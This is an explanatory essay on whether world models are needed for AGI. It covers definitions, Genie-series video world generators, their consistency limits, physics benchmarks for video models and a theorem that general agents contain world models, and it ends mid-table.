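# Are world models needed for AGI, or mainly useful for games and robot training?

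## What world models are, and what "critical path" means

A world model is a system that predicts how an environment will change when something acts in it. Artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories disagree about whether world models are a necessary step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do whatever people can. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the web page for a model that generates explorable worlds as video, describes exploring such worlds as "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". But Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told Alex Kantrowitz in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that models built on text will get to AGI, and that OpenAI has shut down its video-generation product to concentrate on them. On this view, generated worlds are still useful, chiefly for interactive games and training robots.

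Some of the disagreement comes from loosely defined terms. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the team at her company, World Labs, calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI. "AGI" is hardly better defined.

### A predictor of the next state

The technical meaning of "world model" belongs to reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a system learns by trial and error and receives a reward for success. The system that does the trying is an agent: it chooses actions in an environment over many steps. At each step the environment is in some state, written s, which is a full description of what is there, including where each object is and how fast it is moving. The agent takes an action, a, and the environment passes into a new state, s′. A world model is anything that estimates

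P(s′ | s, a),

the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action.

A ball rests on a felt-covered table, 30 centimetres from the edge. The state is the ball's position and speed, and the only action is a light tap. Nine times in ten, a tap moves the ball 10 centimetres towards the edge, and one time in ten the felt holds it in place. A program that stores those odds is a complete world model of this small world. It can also predict several taps ahead by using each predicted state as the next starting point, which produces a sequence called a rollout. Three taps carry the ball to the edge with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. An agent with the goal of keeping the ball on the table can work this out and stop at two taps, even if it has never knocked a ball off.

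Small errors grow in a rollout. If the model predicts a 0.9 chance that a tap moves the ball and the true chance is 0.8, it is off by 0.1 for a single tap. For reaching the edge in three taps, the model predicts about 0.73 and the true chance is about 0.51, so it is off by about 0.22.

In most real settings, the agent never observes the state directly. For example, a camera on one side of a table cannot see a ball behind a mug. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) therefore starts from a formalism in which the agent receives only partial observations and maintains a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in. A world model in this sense has to estimate the current state as well as what comes next.

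The formula doesn't specify how much detail s should hold. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that a world model needs to capture only the aspects of its environment that are useful for prediction and decisions. For the ball, s can include position and speed but leave out the weave of the felt. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company on this idea, has proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next rather than its pixels. The Shanghai team agree that exact pixels should not be the final goal, but they would keep reconstruction as a check, because errors in the reconstructed image show what information the summary has lost.

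The action is harder to drop from the formula. A video generator that turns a written prompt into a finished clip predicts a kind of future, but nobody can act in it, and *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, does not count models that merely produce plausible footage as world models. Physics simulators and game engines, which are hand-written software that stores the objects in a world and computes their motion by fixed rules, fit the formula well. Whether they count is disputed, according to the robotics newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5*, because they don't use a neural network to make predictions. The argument about AGI concerns learned models, and hand-written simulators are discussed mostly as competitors to them.

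A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent or robot uses to choose its next action. In the table example, it might be "tap only if the ball is more than 10 centimetres from the edge", and an agent could learn that rule by trial and error without explicitly estimating P. Some researchers would reply that a good policy implicitly contains a world model. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and coding agents, learns to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text. In that first stage of training it receives no state or set of actions, which is why people argue over whether it has a world model.

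### Internal and generative world models

An internal world model is a predictive model of the environment inside an AI system, whether its designers built it in or it arose in training. In the usual example of one that arose in training, described in *Beyond World Models* (2025), researchers trained a language model on the board game Othello and could then read the board position from its internal activity at each move. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) stresses that the mapping from activity to board must be simple, because a complicated enough decoder could compute the board position itself, and its success would prove little about the network.

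A generative world model produces an environment, usually as video, in which a person or an AI agent can act. An internal world model, by contrast, is one that an agent consults to decide what to do. Genie is the main example of a generative world model. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced its newest version on 27 October. This version generates a world in real time, with sound, as the user moves through it.

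蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, an article on pursuing AGI through world models, describes the earlier Genie 3 as a simulator of video games and reserves the term "true" world model for a mechanism inside an agent. The article's example is Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, which learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft and improves its choices by trying them out in its own predictions. Danijar Hafner, who led the project, makes the same distinction, describing Dreamer 4 as an agent with a world model built in.

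The difference between a generative world model and an internal one lies more in how it is used than in the software. Some robotics laboratories have built a trained video generator into a system that predicts the next frames and the robot's next action together, so the generative model becomes an internal one. World Labs expects much more of this. It sorts world models by output, into renderers (pixels), simulators (states) and planners (actions), and classes Genie 3 as a renderer, which "produces what a viewer would see, not what is". But it is also making a research bet that a model that truly understood how a cup sits on a table should be able to draw it from any angle, simulate a push and plan how a hand would pick it up. The Shanghai team points out that a system may track everything relevant to a decision and draw it badly, or produce strikingly realistic video and still be useless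 for working out what an action would do.

Even so, people often use claims about one kind of world model to support the other. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) first defined world models as systems that use their understanding of the world to simulate it, so that agents can predict the effects of their actions, which is close to the internal sense. They then called world models a key stepping stone to AGI because these provide an unlimited curriculum of simulated environments for training, which is an argument for the generative kind. Someone could accept that a general intelligence must predict the effects of its actions and still doubt that building one requires generated video worlds.

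Endorsements of world models can shift in meaning in the same way. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* reports that LeCun, the Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio all believe world models are essential, but it defines a world model as something an AI system carries inside itself. Their support for world models is therefore not an endorsement of Genie, and LeCun's own architecture is designed to avoid generating pixels. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* likewise notes that in discussions of AGI, the term refers more closely to an internal model than to reconstructed scenes.

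Sceptics make this mistake too. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* objects that convincing fake worlds do not show that AI understands the real one. That may be true, but the Google statements it quotes are about training and testing agents in those worlds. The worlds have to be accurate and varied enough for that purpose, and it matters little whether the generator understands anything.

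Brockman's position makes more sense when the two meanings of "world model" are kept separate. He puts OpenAI's video model Sora on "a different branch of the tech tree" from its GPT language models, and he considers it settled that text can give a model a real conception of how the world works. So he is counting on internal world models to reach AGI, while OpenAI continues the Sora research for robotics.

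### From Craik to Genie

The idea is older than AI. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives and pick the best one before acting. Early AI researchers wrote such models by hand. SHRDLU, a late-1960s program, answered questions about blocks on a tabletop by consulting a simple model of them, but this approach failed in much messier settings. Engineers also arrived at a similar idea. *Business World Model* (2026) cites Francis and Wonham's 1976 internal model principle, under which a good regulator's feedback path must include a copy of the dynamics of the signals the regulator handles.

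By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had rejected explicit models, declaring that "the world is its own best model". He argued that a robot should look at the world instead of consulting a description of it. Other researchers were already starting to learn models from data. Jürgen Schmidhuber used neural networks to model an environment's dynamics in 1990, and around the same time Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture combined real experience, model learning, planning and action in a single loop. Learned models were attractive because an agent that can practise on predictions needs fewer trials in the world.

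*From Masks to Worlds* (2025) dates the concept to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Schmidhuber. The idea is decades older, but the name became popular around then. Their world model was a compressed internal predictor, good enough for control but not meant to be photorealistic. The Dreamer agents then learned policies from imagined rollouts, and MuZero searched ahead through a learned, abstract model. As video generators improved, researchers began to call them world models too, and the Genie series, which began in 2024, let users and agents act inside the video.

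That last step changed how people judge the results. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) objects that authors now assess the same model by how its output looks in one paragraph and by how useful it is in the next. As a result, according to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), the progress reported by vision researchers, who score the frames, cannot be compared with the progress reported by reinforcement-learning researchers, who score the agent's performance. LeCun, who defines a world model as whatever lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", said in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) that "world model" is quickly becoming a buzzword.

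### Two meanings of AGI

"AGI" also needs dividing into two kinds. AGI for computer work is AI that matches skilled people at any work done through a computer, such as programming, accounting, design or running machine-learning experiments. AGI for all work also uses robots to match people at physical work, such as nursing, plumbing or folding laundry.

Neither phrase is standard, and people in the debate seldom say which one they mean. 蒋 describes the ideal as human-like flexibility in any field and any task, which would include physical tasks such as laundry, but concedes that the concept is elastic. LeCun dislikes the term AGI, and in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* he calls it a misnomer because human intelligence is itself quite specialised. Brockman puts two products at the top of OpenAI's list, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and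 both are mostly computer work. Google DeepMind calls Genie 4's worlds a stepping stone because, it says, training in them brings agents closer to "successful deployment in the physical world". The two companies could both be right, since they are describing different kinds of work.

If AGI includes physical work, it requires robots that can do what people do, so world models are needed for AGI if they are needed to train those robots. They could be useful for that training without being needed, since robots can also learn from human operators who steer them remotely, from ordinary video, and in hand-written simulators. *TWIRL #5* describes hand-written simulators as the most widely deployed option because learned models are mostly not yet good enough. The newsletter's author thinks the companies building general-purpose world models are betting that real-world data and video will never be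 enough, and calls that bet pessimistic but not crazy.

The narrower definition does not rule out a need for world models either. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues that agents are held back wherever trials are slow or expensive, including in machine-learning engineering as well as robotics. An agent may wait hours or days to learn whether a change to a training run helped. A model that predicted the outcome would let it learn from many more attempts. If that argument is right, some kind of world model would speed up AI research, although it would simulate experiments on a computer cluster rather than landscapes like Genie's.

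### The critical path

In project planning, the critical path is the chain of steps that determines the finishing date, so a delay to any of them delays the whole project. When builders put up a house, losing a week on its walls delays the roof, and so the house, by a week. A week lost on the garden wall may not delay anything, because that wall would have been finished early anyway. The contract can still require the garden wall, so a step can be necessary without being on the critical path. A laboratory deciding where to put its people and computers has reason to care about which steps are on the critical path.

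In this invented example, which is not a forecast, two lines of work start today. Coding and AI research take 4 years to automate, and at that point AGI for computer work exists. World models and robots need 6 years of work at the ordinary pace, but that work goes four times as fast once AI research is automated. The 2 years' worth of work left after year 4 therefore takes half a year. AGI for all work, which requires both lines to be finished, exists after 4.5 years.

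Suppose each line is delayed by a year, one at a time. If automated research arrives at year 5, 1 year's worth of robot work remains. That work takes a quarter of a year, so everything is finished at year 5.25, which is 0.75 years later than without the delay. If world models and robots need 7 years of work instead of 6, 3 years' worth remains at year 4. That work takes 0.75 years, so everything is finished at year 4.75, which is 0.25 years later than without the delay.

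In general, let A be the years until research is automated, W the years of robot work at the ordinary pace, and k the speed-up. As long as W is larger than A, the finishing date is A + (W − A)/k. An extra year on A costs 1 − 1/k years, and an extra year on W costs 1/k. With A at 4 and W at 6:

| Speed-up from automated research | Both finished (years) | Cost of a one-year delay to coding and AI research | Cost of a one-year delay to world models and robots |
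|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 times | 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 times | 4.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With no speed-up, the date depends only on robots, so a one-year delay in coding would not change it. With a speed-up of more than a factor of two, a one-year delay in coding pushes the date back more than a one-year delay in robots. AGI for computer work arrives at year 4 in every row, however late the robots are.

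All this assumes that automating research does not require a generative world model. Suppose instead that the last of the 4 years of coding and research work cannot begin until such a model exists, and that building the model takes the first 5 of the 6 years of the other line. Research then stalls at year 3, resumes at year 5 and is automated at year 6. The robots are also ready by then, so there is nothing left to speed up, and a year's delay to the world model delays everything by a year. The speed-up may also be uneven. If half of the robot work left at year 4 in the original schedule consists of trials with real machines that more research cannot speed up, the finishing date moves from year 4.5 to year 5.25.

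### Three claims to test

The case for leaving generated worlds aside, at least for now, consists of three claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

1. Coding and AI research advance without generative world models. This is compatible with language models having, or needing, internal ones. It would fail if agents stalled at computer work for want of simulated environments to practise in.

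2. Automated research then supplies what is missing, including better world models and robots. Everything here depends on the size of k and on how much of the work it applies to. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, asks whether AI could take over more of the engineering of a robot, which today means specialists assembling perception, grasping, motion planning and recovery from errors for each new job. The same article lists a shortage that faster engineering may not cure, which is that robots have no store of physical experience comparable to the text available to language models.

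3. Generated worlds pay off in games and robot training. They have to beat game engines and physics simulators that already work, or do something those cannot. Success with robots would also count for Google DeepMind's side of the argument if AGI means AGI for all work, and how much it counted would depend on whether the robots could have learned the same skills some other way.

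## How Genie-style systems generate worlds, and how accurate those worlds are

Genie makes a world by predicting video one frame at a time. It predicts each frame from the earlier frames and the user's key press, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A game engine instead keeps a list of the objects in the world, updates the list and draws each frame from it. Whether a generated world can replace an engine, for players or for training agents, depends largely on how well prediction can substitute for that list.

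### Learning the controls from unlabelled video

*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version. The team trained it on about 30,000 hours of internet video of people playing two-dimensional platform games, in which a character runs and jumps across a scrolling landscape. The videos did not record which buttons the players pressed, so the team had to recover the actions from the pictures alone. They used three neural networks.

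The first is a tokenizer, which compresses the video by replacing small patches of each frame with tokens, which are codes from a fixed vocabulary of 1,024. The other networks can then process the tokens much as a language model processes words, with far less computation than raw pixels would take.

The second is a latent action model, which infers what happened between one frame and the next. During training, its encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and represents the change as one of just eight codes. A decoder then predicts the next frame using only the earlier frames and the code.

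The method works because the code is so small. A choice among eight carries 3 bits of information, while an uncompressed colour frame at the first Genie's size, 160 by 90 pixels, takes about 346,000 bits. The encoder therefore cannot fit the picture into the code, and training leads it to encode what helps the decoder most, which is whatever the decoder could not predict from the earlier frames. In a platform game the ground stays put and the clouds drift steadily, so the unpredictable part is usually what the player did. The codes came to correspond to moves such as going left or jumping, although nobody had labelled them. The method should work less well in footage where most of the unpredictable changes have some other cause, such as other characters.

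The third network, the dynamics model, takes the tokens of past frames and an action code and predicts the tokens of the next frame, which the tokenizer turns back into pixels. After training, the team can discard the encoder that inferred the actions, because it needs to see the following frame, which doesn't exist yet during play. Instead, a person picks one of the eight codes and learns by trial and error which one means "jump".

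In symbols, the first Genie estimates

P(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t, a_1, …, a_t),

where each x is a frame and each a is an action. The past frames stand in for the state in the textbook formula. Anything that they don't show is missing from the prediction, and so is anything in frames too old for the model to use. The first Genie could use only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play at the speed of its training videos. It was also far too slow to play. As Kowatek's *Google's Genie 2 "world model" reveal leaves more questions than answers* recounts, it generated about one frame a second.

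### What Genie 2 and Genie 3 changed

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) moved from flat platform games to three-dimensional scenes. The user supplies a single image, which can itself come from an image generator, and then moves through the scene with a keyboard and mouse. The model has to infer what the keys should control, so that in a picture of a robot in the woods, for example, the arrow keys move the robot and not the trees.

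Genie 2 still compresses the video and predicts each frame from earlier ones, but it generates the frames by diffusion. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture is left. Genie 2 also uses classifier-free guidance to make the controls more responsive. The model makes one prediction with the player's action, such as pressing "forward", and one without it, then exaggerates the difference between them.

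Genie 2 could also redraw parts of a scene that had gone out of view. It kept a world consistent for up to a minute, though most published examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* reports that Genie 2 had a resolution of 360p and often began to hallucinate well before the minute was up.

Genie 3, from August 2025, was the first in the series to combine real-time play with a reasonably sharp picture. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that it outputs 720p video at 24 frames a second, which leaves about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame. It produces roughly 1,500 times as many pixels a second as the first Genie did. They say its environments remain largely consistent for several minutes and its visual memory extends back up to one minute.

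These two figures measure different things. A street can look like the same street for several minutes even though a shop the player passed two minutes ago reappears with a different sign. One minute of memory is 1,440 frames at Genie 3's speed, still far more than the first Genie's 16. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call Genie 3's consistency emergent, meaning that nobody programmed it into the model. They contrast it with methods such as Gaussian splatting, which build an explicit three-dimensional representation of a scene. That representation keeps the scenes consistent, but they are much less dynamic.

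| Version | Picture | Speed | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie (early 2024) | 160 × 90 pixels, two-dimensional games | About 1 frame a second | Uses the last 16 frames |
| Genie 2 (December 2024) | 360p, three-dimensional scenes | Real time only at reduced quality | Up to a minute, mostly 10 to 20 seconds in the examples |
| Genie 3 (August 2025) | 720p | 24 frames a second | A few minutes, with visual memory of up to one minute |

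Long sessions are hard because every frame builds on earlier predictions, so a mistake can carry into later frames. As a made-up example, suppose each frame has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a lasting error, such as a window vanishing from a wall. At 24 frames a second, the chance of avoiding any such error would be 24% over one minute and 6% over two. To have a 90% chance of an error-free minute, the model would have to reduce the error rate to about one in 13,700 frames.

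Genie 3 also let users type in events, such as a change of weather or a new character, but an agent in the world could not necessarily cause these events itself. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list the narrow range of actions open to agents first among the model's limitations. This matters for training because even a convincing kitchen is a poor place to learn cooking if the agent can do little more than walk around in it.

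### Genie 4

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, and eligible subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan got access on 18 November, according to Rivas and Kumar's *Genie 4 is now available* (2026). Genie 4 puts more emphasis on changing a world while it runs. 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), a Chinese report that asks whether Genie 4 can only last two minutes, describes one user's test with a scene of a mouse in a suit at a Victorian tea table. The user typed that a porcupine walks by and that the mouse grows wings and flies. The mouse took off and landed on a coffee cup while a row of porcupines passed behind it.

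Genie 4 is also the first of the series to generate sound, including background noise, music and dialogue. Hang Qi, a research engineer at DeepMind, said a single model predicts sound and picture together, according to 凤凰网. In principle, this helps synchronize sounds with actions, such as a crunch with a footstep, because the model doesn't have to fit a soundtrack to finished pictures.

The larger change is the role of Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. One of them, Gemini Omni, grounds the scene's look and behaviour in the real world. Gangwar (2026) explains in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like real life* that another, Gemini 3.8 Flash, breaks a request into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and revises the steps if the user asks for something unplanned. If a stove catches fire in a generated kitchen, smoke should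 appear, then the sprinklers should come on and the people should react. A model that only continues the video may not keep these events in order, but a planner such as Flash can keep prompting it with the next step.

*拉爆游戏引擎？深度拆解 Genie 4* (郑佳美, 2026), a technical analysis for the Chinese site Leiphone, describes a weakness in this arrangement. The instruction that describes the next step may also influence whether the step appears to succeed. Google's examples include a robot arm that dispenses liquid into a laboratory plate. If Genie 4 is told that the arm fills a well, it may draw a filled well even if the pipette was badly aimed. Gemini then inspects the picture and marks the step as complete. The planner has checked the scene against its own request, not against any independent physics. An agent that practised in this world would get the same result from good and bad aim, so it would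 have no reason to aim well.

Timing is also difficult because Genie 4 has to keep producing frames while Gemini is still computing what should happen next. In 郑佳美's example, a motorcycle approaching a red light may already be in the junction by the time the instruction to slow down arrives. DeepMind has not published Genie 4's full architecture or said how it schedules the two models, so outsiders cannot tell how well the system handles either problem.

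Google is fairly open about the results. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists these limitations:

- Visual details and object permanence, meaning that things continue to exist while out of sight, can drift. The drift becomes more noticeable in longer sessions, after several complex edits, and as the user moves around the scene.
- Complex interactions between users, several independent agents and a shared environment remain a research problem.
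- The model cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy.
- Text is often legible only if the user included it in the opening description.
- A session supports around a minute of continuous interaction.
- The accuracy of the sound still needs work.

Google listed the same limitations for Genie 3 involving other agents, real places and text. It also listed the narrow range of actions open to agents and a session length of a few minutes, but did not mention drifting details or sound.

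### Does Genie 4 last longer than Genie 3?

Published figures for how long these worlds last seem to contradict each other. DeepMind said in 2025 that Genie 3 supported a few minutes of interaction, and *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, the abstract of a talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, also gives a duration of minutes. But Gangwar reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, "double Genie 3's limit", which would put Genie 3's limit at one minute.

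The one-minute limit was almost certainly a limit of the app, not of the Genie 3 model. In January 2026 Google released Project Genie, a web app that lets subscribers use Genie 3. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) lists a limit of 60 seconds on each generation. Google said that each session ties up a dedicated chip, so short sessions let more people try the app, according to Particle News' *Google launches Project Genie, an experimental tool for AI-built interactive worlds*. 凤凰网, citing The Verge, compares Genie 4's two minutes with the trial version of Genie 3, which fits the app's 60-second limit.

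overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026) reports that Genie 3 now allows up to three minutes of exploration per generation, up from 60 seconds. That is longer than either figure given for Genie 4, which is one minute on Google's own page and two minutes in the press. The two Genie 4 figures may describe different things, such as the length of a session in the app and the longest scene that has stayed consistent in testing, but Google has not explained the difference.

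So Genie 4 is not evidence that generated worlds are lasting longer. It may well be better within its minute or two, and sound and richer pictures probably use computation that could have gone into longer sessions. But Google set the one-minute limit to share out its chips, so it is a poor starting point for projecting a trend to two minutes and then to hours.

### A locked door

Suppose a player finds a door locked, walks away and comes back 90 seconds later. A game engine stores the door's position, appearance and locked state in memory. It stops drawing the door when the player turns away, but the stored record doesn't change. When the player returns, the engine reads the record and draws the same door, still locked. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) uses a locked door to show that a game engine never has to make up whether the door is locked.

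In a world like Genie 3's, the door exists only in past frames. Genie 3's visual memory reaches back about a minute, so after 90 seconds the model may no longer have access to the frames that showed the door. If it doesn't, it draws a door that suits the corridor, and the new door may not resemble the old one.

The lock is harder for the model to keep consistent than the paint, because a locked door looks just like an unlocked one that is closed. The only visible evidence of the lock was the moment when the handle didn't turn. Once that moment has dropped out of the model's memory, the model predicts what usually happens in its training videos. If nine in ten doors in those videos open when someone pushes them, this one will probably open too. An agent trained there might wrongly learn that it can open a locked door by leaving for a minute and coming back.

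Generated worlds keep some facts longer than others. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan, Arar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to imitate the shooting game Doom. The model used only about three seconds of past frames, far too little to keep a record of the rooms that the player had left. It could keep track of the player's ammunition and health for much longer, because the game always displays both on the screen. Its short clips still looked right. When people saw them beside short clips of the real game, they picked out the real one only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

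Oasis, a generated imitation of Minecraft from the same year, failed more dramatically. Willison (2024), in *4th December 2024*, noticed that whenever the player looked straight up or down, the model lost the surroundings and produced a new world. At those moments, the recent frames showed only sky or dirt, which could belong to almost any place.

Designers can lengthen the memory, as Google did with Genie 3, or add a written record beside the video. A written record seems a natural fit for Genie 4 because it uses Gemini, although Google has not said that Genie 4 keeps one. But the record could conflict with the video. 郑佳美 imagines a log that lists a door as closed while the new frame shows it open. Someone may have opened the door, the log may be out of date, or the picture may have drifted, and the system needs some way to decide which happened. An engine avoids this conflict because it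 keeps only one record and draws everything from it.

This reliability takes labour, because somebody has to write a rule or make an asset for everything that can happen in an engine's world. Making a mouse sprout wings in the middle of tea would require a new model, new animation and some code for flight, whereas the user of Genie 4 only typed a sentence. An engine guarantees that the same rules apply every time, but those rules need not be realistic. Plenty of games have locks that hold perfectly and heroes who can jump three times their own height. This consistency may not matter much for a short film shot, but a game with keys and locks depends on it.

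### Testing whether video models learn physics

A generated world can also go wrong within a single view, if things fall, bounce or pour in ways they wouldn't in reality. Researchers have tested video generators for such errors directly. The best-known results date from 2024 and 2025, before Genie 4, and most concern models that continue a clip and take no actions from a user.

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a video model learns the physical laws behind its training videos. They trained diffusion models on videos from a simple two-dimensional simulator, so they always knew the correct motion. The videos showed balls moving at constant speed, colliding elastically or following the curve of a thrown object. They then gave the models the first few frames of new videos and measured the speed of the balls in the frames the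 models generated.

The predictions were nearly perfect when the new videos had speeds and sizes within the training range, and they improved with more data and larger models. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times as large, and neither more data nor larger models fixed them. This suggests that the models had not learned the law of constant motion, which would have let them predict the motion of a slower ball accurately.

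A model trained only on fast balls tended to speed up a slow ball until it matched the ones in the training videos. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square. The team concluded that the models were copying the most similar training example, and that similarity depended most on colour, then size, then speed, and least on shape.

The researchers also tested scenes that combined several kinds of object in ways the models had not seen. Human judges found 67% of the generated videos physically abnormal when the training set had 6 combinations, but only 10% when it had 60. This result is more hopeful for Genie, because real footage contains an enormous variety of combinations and most new scenes are mixtures of familiar things. The models were small and the scenes very simple, so the experiment cannot show how far the result applies to Genie. It does suggest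 that errors are more likely in events unlike anything in the training footage. That matters because rare and dangerous events are among the main things people want to simulate.

*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed, Culp, Swersky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that uses footage of real objects. Its 396 videos show 66 situations involving solids, liquids, light, magnetism and heat, each filmed twice from three angles. A model received the opening of a video, either as three seconds of footage or as a single frame, and had to generate the next five seconds. The score depended on whether movement occurred in the right place, at the right time and in the right amount.

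Even real events don't repeat exactly, so the team used the difference between the two takes to define a score of 100%. No model in the original study reached 30%. The models did quite well on some events, such as paint smearing across glass, and badly on others, such as a knife cutting a tangerine. OpenAI's Sora produced the most realistic-looking videos but scored close to the bottom on physics. Across the models, the team found no significant link between how realistic the videos looked and how well they scored on physics.

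Physics-IQ is a strict test because it compares a prediction with one particular outcome. A model could generate a physically possible splash and lose marks because the real splash went elsewhere. *VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng, Bitton and colleagues, 2025) used a looser test, in which people judged whether generated videos of everyday actions followed the prompt and obeyed common-sense physics. On the harder prompts, the best model did both in only 22% of cases. Violations of the conservation of mass and momentum were especially common. The models did poorly even when any plausible outcome was acceptable, so strict scoring can't fully explain the low scores on Physics-IQ.

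Tests of object permanence in AI systems borrow from experiments with babies. Psychologists show a baby an impossible event, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and see whether the baby looks for longer than usual. Bordes, Garrido, Kao and colleagues (2025) built *IntPhys 2* from matching videos of possible and impossible events. In some of the impossible videos, objects vanish; in others, they change form, jump from place to place or pass through one another. A system passes if it rates the possible version as more plausible. People were almost always right, while most of the AI models did no better than guessing. The benchmark tests recognition, not generation, so a low score doesn't prove that the same system would generate a vanishing toy. But there is no obvious reason to expect a model that rates vanishing toys as plausible to avoid generating them.

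These scores are for older models and can't be assumed to apply to Genie 4, which also uses Gemini. Google gave no equivalent figures for Genie 4. Popular AI points out that the launch examples came without a reproducible physics benchmark comparing predicted motion with measured motion. The evidence for Genie 4's physics is therefore mostly videos that Google chose.

### What a selected demonstration can show

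A chosen clip proves that a model produced something at least once, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Genie 4's clips show collisions, flowing cloth and crowds generated in real time, which were far beyond the first Genie. But if a model keeps a scene intact in only one try out of five, a team that makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one good clip. Viewers who see only that clip can't distinguish the model from one that nearly always succeeds.

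Editing also makes it harder to judge how accurate the worlds are. According to the small print for Genie 4, the recordings show real-time interactions, but Google has shortened the sequences. Because the worlds drift as a session goes on, the missing parts matter. The Genie 2 sample videos were even less representative of what players would see, because Parker-Holder and colleagues made them with the slower, higher-quality version of the model rather than the one people could play in real time. To their credit, they disclosed this and also published some outtakes, including one in which a ghost appears in a garden although the player has done nothing.

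Popular AI collected several errors that viewers had spotted in Google's Genie 4 videos. A second castle appears as the camera moves during a dragon flight, and a castle tower changes from square to round within about ten seconds. In a motorcycle scene, a rider who starts without a helmet later has one, although Google's prompt specified that the driver wears none. These are viewers' observations, not results from a controlled test. But Google had every reason to leave such errors out of the footage it selected, so ordinary sessions probably contain more of them. The errors don't show that Genie 4 lacks any internal representation of space, since a system could have one and use it unreliably.

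A clip also shows only one course of action. To be useful for training, a world has to respond differently when the agent acts differently, but a video of a successful grasp doesn't show what would have happened if the hand had missed. Genie 2's launch included a better demonstration, in which several videos began from the same frame and a player acted differently in each. 郑佳美 proposes a stricter test that keeps the starting scene fixed, changes one action, and checks whether the outcome changes as physics requires.

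Popular AI suggests similar experiments for memory, such as putting an object behind a wall, walking away, and returning to see whether the same object is still there. Testers should make many attempts and count all of them. Even 30 successes in a row wouldn't rule out a model that fails one time in ten, since such a model would have that streak about 4% of the time.

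## Theoretical arguments that general intelligence needs a model of the world

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and two colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody built one in. Engineers have trained agents to do many different tasks without giving them an explicit model of their surroundings, which is some evidence for Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. Under the theorem's assumptions, however, this approach can't reach human-level AI unless the agent learns a world model. The theorem concerns internal world models, not generated ones.

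### What the theorem assumes

The environment has states, actions and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), as in the textbook definition of a world model. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. These assumptions are standard in the field, but only the assumption of at least two actions holds in the real world. For example, no sequence of actions can make a smashed cup whole again.

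A simple goal is a desired outcome plus a time, which can be "now", "at the next step" or "eventually". A more complex goal can combine simple goals into a sequence, or allow the agent to choose between several sequences. The depth of a goal, written n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either fix a machine, which takes a long series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare its chances of repairing the machine with its chances of finding an engineer.

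The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could have, where δ is the agent's regret. If the best possible robot would get the machine fixed or reported 80% of the time, a robot with 10% regret must do so at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or internal structure.

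### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof shows how an observer can work out the transition probabilities just by offering the agent goals and watching what it does first. Take the ball on the felt table again, but suppose that a tap now moves it with probability 0.8 and that the agent can always put it back. The observer offers a choice of two goals:

- ring a bell, then tap the ball five times and have it move at most k times; or
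- blow a whistle, then tap the ball five times and have it move more than k times.

The agent must commit to a result before the first tap, and afterwards it can't influence how often the ball moves. Its best choice is therefore the more likely result.

| k | Chance of at most k moves | Chance of more than k moves | Better opening |
|---|---|---|---|
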